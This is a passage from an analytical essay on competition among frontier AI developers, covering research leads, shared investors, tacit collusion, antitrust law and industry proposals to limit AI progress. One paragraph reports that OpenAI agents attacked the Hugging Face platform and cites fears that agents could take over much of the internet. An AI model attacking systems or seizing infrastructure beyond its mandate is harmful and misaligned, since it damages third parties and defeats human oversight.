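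Even then, a company's lead, measured in months, need not grow. Suppose better methods raise efficiency tenfold a year. A company three months ahead then gets 10^0.25 = 1.8 times as much from each chip. If automation doubled the pace, to a hundredfold a year, the same lead would give it 3.2 times as much. But a follower with equal resources would reach the same stage three months later and speed up in the same way. The lag would grow only if the follower progressed more slowly than the leader had from the same point, most likely because it had fewer chips for agents and experiments.

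Automated research would make the large compute contracts more valuable, because a company could use chips to develop know-how while relying less on scarce human researchers. A company like Moonshot would find it harder to make up for a shortage of chips with talented staff.

Leaks help companies that trail the leading developer. Keeping a model in-house prevents competitors from distilling it, but employees can still take ideas to another company. They may take less as AI agents do more of the work, since an engineer who didn't write the code or run the experiments may not remember why a method succeeded. The developer would still have to protect its records and weights from theft.

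### Two refutations in one month

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. According to the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero, so the exponent must grow in proportion to n. Both companies found methods whose exponent grows more slowly than n.

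Anthropic said that an internal Claude model had found the core of its algorithm on 16 October without human input. OpenAI released its own refutation, with a computer-checked proof, on 26 October. A company that was six months ahead and had been working on the problem all along would probably have solved it in the spring. The timing therefore suggests that the two companies' internal models were close in ability, at least in this kind of mathematics.

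However, a single problem is a small sample. Either company may have had a capable model for months before anyone tried it on the problem, and OpenAI's release date does not show when its model found the answer. Anthropic's date precedes OpenAI's release, so its model cannot have learned the method from the published proof, though rumours might have prompted staff to try the problem. The companies' other results are harder to compare because Anthropic's best-known result is a single famous proof, while OpenAI's is a collection of hundreds.

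The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the release. Knowing that a solution exists evidently makes another much easier to find, as it did for the developers who followed OpenAI's o1. A company that withholds its model can still help competitors by announcing what the model has done. If OpenAI and Anthropic are as close as the refutations suggest, secrecy gives neither much of a lead over the other, and their unreleased models mainly give them an advantage over companies that cannot afford to train similar ones.

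## Shared investors and proposed common limits: is there collusion?

No public evidence shows that the leading AI developers have agreed not to compete. But some of them share investors, and since September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for common limits on AI progress. Shared investors can weaken competition without any agreement, but common limits would need something close to one, even if their purpose is safety. If either is keeping the leaders ahead, what Hymer called the removal of conflict would explain their position at least as well as their advantages do.

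### What counts as collusion

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101 of the EU treaty also covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly coordinate without a full agreement, and it lists limits on technical development among its examples of prohibited conduct. Neither law requires a signed agreement. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), the US Supreme Court found a conspiracy among film distributors because each went along with a proposal that it knew the others had also received.

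Tacit collusion involves no agreement, so American law does not forbid it by itself. A plaintiff has to show something more, such as conduct that would make no sense for a company acting alone.

The economist George Stigler explained in 1964 that colluding firms have to settle on terms, notice when somebody cheats, and punish the cheat. Suppose n equal firms share a monopoly profit M in each period. A firm that undercuts the others takes all of M once, after which competition drives everyone's profit to zero. If a dollar in the next period is worth δ today, cooperating pays when

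(M/n) × 1/(1 − δ) ≥ M, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two firms need a δ of at least 0.5, and four need 0.75. A period is the time a cheat can profit before the others react. Competitors see a cut in a published price within days, so δ is close to 1 and collusion is easy to sustain. A company can hide research for much longer. Suppose it can do so for a year, interest is 10%, and there is a 30% chance that a new technology ends the arrangement that year. Then δ is 0.7/1.1 = 0.64, which is enough for two firms but not for three. By this reasoning, AI developers would find it easier to collude on prices than on research.

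### Would tacit collusion work in frontier AI?

Some conditions favour collusion. There are only a few frontier developers, and they publish their prices. Developers of closed models also rarely change a price after launch, as one would expect of companies that avoid price wars. But they keep releasing better models at about the old price, which amounts to a price cut, and large customers can negotiate private discounts that competitors don't see.

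Demand is far from stable. In a 2003 report for the European Commission, *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, Marc Ivaldi and four other economists showed that the larger future profits from growth give firms more reason to cooperate today but also attract new competitors. Innovation is a clearer obstacle to collusion, because a company that expects to pull far ahead has little to gain from restraint, and competitors with worse products can do little to punish it.

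The developers' costs also differ. Google designs its own chips, Anthropic rents most of its capacity, and SpaceXAI can use its parent's data centres. In August, SpaceXAI priced Grok 4.6 more than 60% below its main competitors, which a company trying to keep prices up would not do. Outsiders such as Moonshot could also break an arrangement among the American leaders by serving customers who find Claude or GPT too expensive.

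Tacit collusion on price therefore looks unlikely, even with Anthropic's 85% margin after serving costs, which customers' preference for its models could explain.

### What the authorities found about the investors

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic in 2023. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, based on documents the FTC had ordered the five companies to hand over. By then Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google more than $2 billion.

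The staff found that the cloud companies held significant equity in the developers and rights to a share of their revenue. The cloud companies also had some rights to be consulted, some control over the developers' decisions and some exclusivity, for example over where a developer could buy computing power or offer its models. The developers had to spend much of the money invested in them on their investor's cloud services. The cloud companies also received sensitive technical and business information that other companies could not get.

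The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for other developers to obtain chips and engineers, and harder for the partners to switch cloud providers. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, dissented from part of the report.

European and British authorities asked a narrower question, whether the investments were mergers.

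| Authority and date | Investment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, June 2024 | Microsoft in OpenAI | not a merger, because Microsoft had no lasting control |
| UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), September 2024 | Amazon in Anthropic | no review, because Anthropic's British business was too small |
| CMA, November 2024 | Google in Anthropic | no review, because Google had no material influence |
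| CMA, March 2025 | Microsoft in OpenAI | no review, because Microsoft's influence dated from 2019 and had not become control |

None of these decisions found the investments harmless to competition. The CMA's head of mergers made this point about Microsoft and OpenAI, and the European Commission said it would keep examining exclusivity terms.

Since then the exclusivity has weakened, but ownership overlaps more. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft received about 27% of the company and gave up its right of first refusal on supplying new computing capacity. A month later Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon therefore have a financial interest in both of the largest independent developers, and Google has one in a direct competitor of its own.

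### How a shared investor can soften competition

A price cut that moves customers from one developer to another reduces the two companies' combined profit, because customers keep some of the money. Suppose OpenAI cuts its price and gains $80 million in profit, while Anthropic loses $100 million. An investor with 10% of each company gains $8 million and loses $10 million, so it would prefer that OpenAI had not cut its price. With these figures, an investor in both companies benefits from the cut only if its percentage stake in OpenAI is more than 1.25 times its stake in Anthropic.

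Microsoft's stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic are too unequal for this to matter much. Its $5 billion investment would have bought about 1.4% of Anthropic at the valuation of roughly $350 billion reported at the time. With 27% of OpenAI, Microsoft would gain $21.6 million from the price cut through OpenAI and lose $1.4 million through Anthropic. Later share sales have changed both percentages, but probably not enough to make the price cut a net loss for Microsoft. Amazon's position is harder to judge because its stakes in the two companies may be closer in value.

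Google both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. Court filings showed in early 2025 that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, without voting rights or a board seat. With that share, Google would lose $14 through its investment for every $100 of profit it took from Anthropic, which only slightly reduces its incentive to compete.

A revenue share can raise prices even if the investor owns nothing else. If serving a customer costs $15 and the developer owes its investor 20% of revenue, it has to charge at least $18.75 to break even on that customer.

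An investor's preference affects prices only if managers act on it. They may do so because the investor has votes or a veto, or because they already know what their owners want. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, which removed one channel of influence. The flow of information that the FTC's staff described may matter more, because a cloud company that supplies two competing developers can see when each is preparing a large training run. Anthropic's prospectus also mentions this risk.

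Evidence from other industries is disputed. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu reported in 2018 that American air fares were 3–7% higher because the same funds owned shares in competing airlines. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the data and found no such effect. Nobody seems to have made a similar estimate for AI developers, whose prices are much harder to compare because their products change every few months.

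### The proposals to slow down

The recent calls for coordination began with Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. He feared that a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argued that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

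Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support.

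OpenAI made a more specific proposal in November. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits measured by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may exceed people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and that a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

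Developers want common limits because a company that stops alone loses customers to those that continue, and the risk may not fall much. Altman and Brockman wrote in their post, which Constantin quotes, that OpenAI's September pause in training and testing its most capable models had come "at a real competitive cost".

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and agreed that AI must not improve itself without human oversight, but he saw three drawbacks in a limit based on perplexity. Perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable, developers could easily game it, and the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Similarly, when regulators set American airlines' fares before 1978, the airlines competed through extra flights and better meals instead. Ivanov estimates that a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of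 progress, if results from open-weight models also apply to closed ones.

### The competition-law objection

An agreement to hold back a better product can harm customers as much as an agreement to raise its price. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. They had not fixed prices. AI developers that agreed to cap capability would also be limiting technical development. Unlike the car makers, whose agreement kept exhaust dirtier, they would be aiming to make their product safer.

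A good motive may not be a defence in the United States. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), holding that companies cannot justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Developers who say that racing each other is dangerous make a similar argument. Shared safety tests would be easier to defend, because they leave each company free to decide what to build.

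In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed in California on 18 September, four consumers allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that certain safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

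The Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are false or object to companies asking the government for regulation. Lehane's statement is their best evidence, since it shows that competitors were in contact. But competitors can work together on safety without agreeing to slow down. Nor is a proposal evidence of collusion, since a company planning a secret cartel would be unlikely to publish an essay asking for permission.

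The government has been hostile to an antitrust exemption. Ferguson, speaking for himself, said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (quoted in Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). In late September the president and six AI companies instead signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

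Competition experts are less hostile to cooperation but also dislike an exemption. Most anonymous respondents in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought existing law was adequate, and many wanted official guidance. For example, the Justice Department can tell companies in a business review letter whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that, after the engineers' case, authorities are allowed to weigh safety against lost competition at all. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, went further and called the request for an exemption "a ruse".

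### Who would gain from a limit?

The suspicion of collusion has some basis. In Sutton's model, competitors keep raising their research spending to win customers from each other, so an agreed limit would save them money. Anthropic spent $6.5 billion on research computing in the first half of 2026. If a common limit had let it cut that by a fifth without losing customers, it would have saved $1.3 billion. Amodei himself says one merit of coordination is that developers could gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

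But if a limit bound only the leaders, they would soon lose their lead. The best open-weight model was about three months behind in early December, so followers might reach a fixed ceiling within months, or somewhat later if they rely on answers from the leaders' models for training. The leaders would profit for long only if the limit also bound followers, or if the required safeguards were too expensive for smaller companies. Ferguson's concern about barriers to entry therefore applies more to legislation than to a voluntary pact. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation that would include audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits. Whether this legislation would protect the leaders depends on details such as which companies it covers and who pays for the evaluators.

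The proposals also lack most of what Stigler thought collusion requires. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Embedded evaluators and published perplexity figures would make cheating easier to notice, which would shorten the time in which a company could secretly pull ahead and so make restraint easier to sustain. Safety agreements and cartels both need this kind of monitoring to work, which is a good reason to have a public authority do the monitoring.

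### Rivals with some of the same owners

The companies don't appear to have slowed down since September. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models, and by Raschka's figures the public frontier rose about twice as fast in the autumn as in the summer. Four companies that had agreed to hold back would probably show some sign of it, though the frontier might have risen even faster without the talks.

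The developers also compete in ways that cost them money. Prices for a given capability have fallen steeply, the lead has changed hands several times, and Meta offered researchers enormous sums to leave its competitors. xAI sued OpenAI over staff and secrets. Karpf (2026), who doubts that the industry should regulate itself, describes the companies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* as in an outright race for customers and investors, with Anthropic winning. Safety is also partly an area of competition. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, so that those companies will copy the practices.

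The shared investments give Microsoft, Amazon and Google some reason to prefer milder competition, but there is no public sign that any of them has made a developer raise a price or delay a model. So far, funding from Amazon and Google has done more to make Anthropic a strong competitor to OpenAI and to Google's own models than to restrain it.
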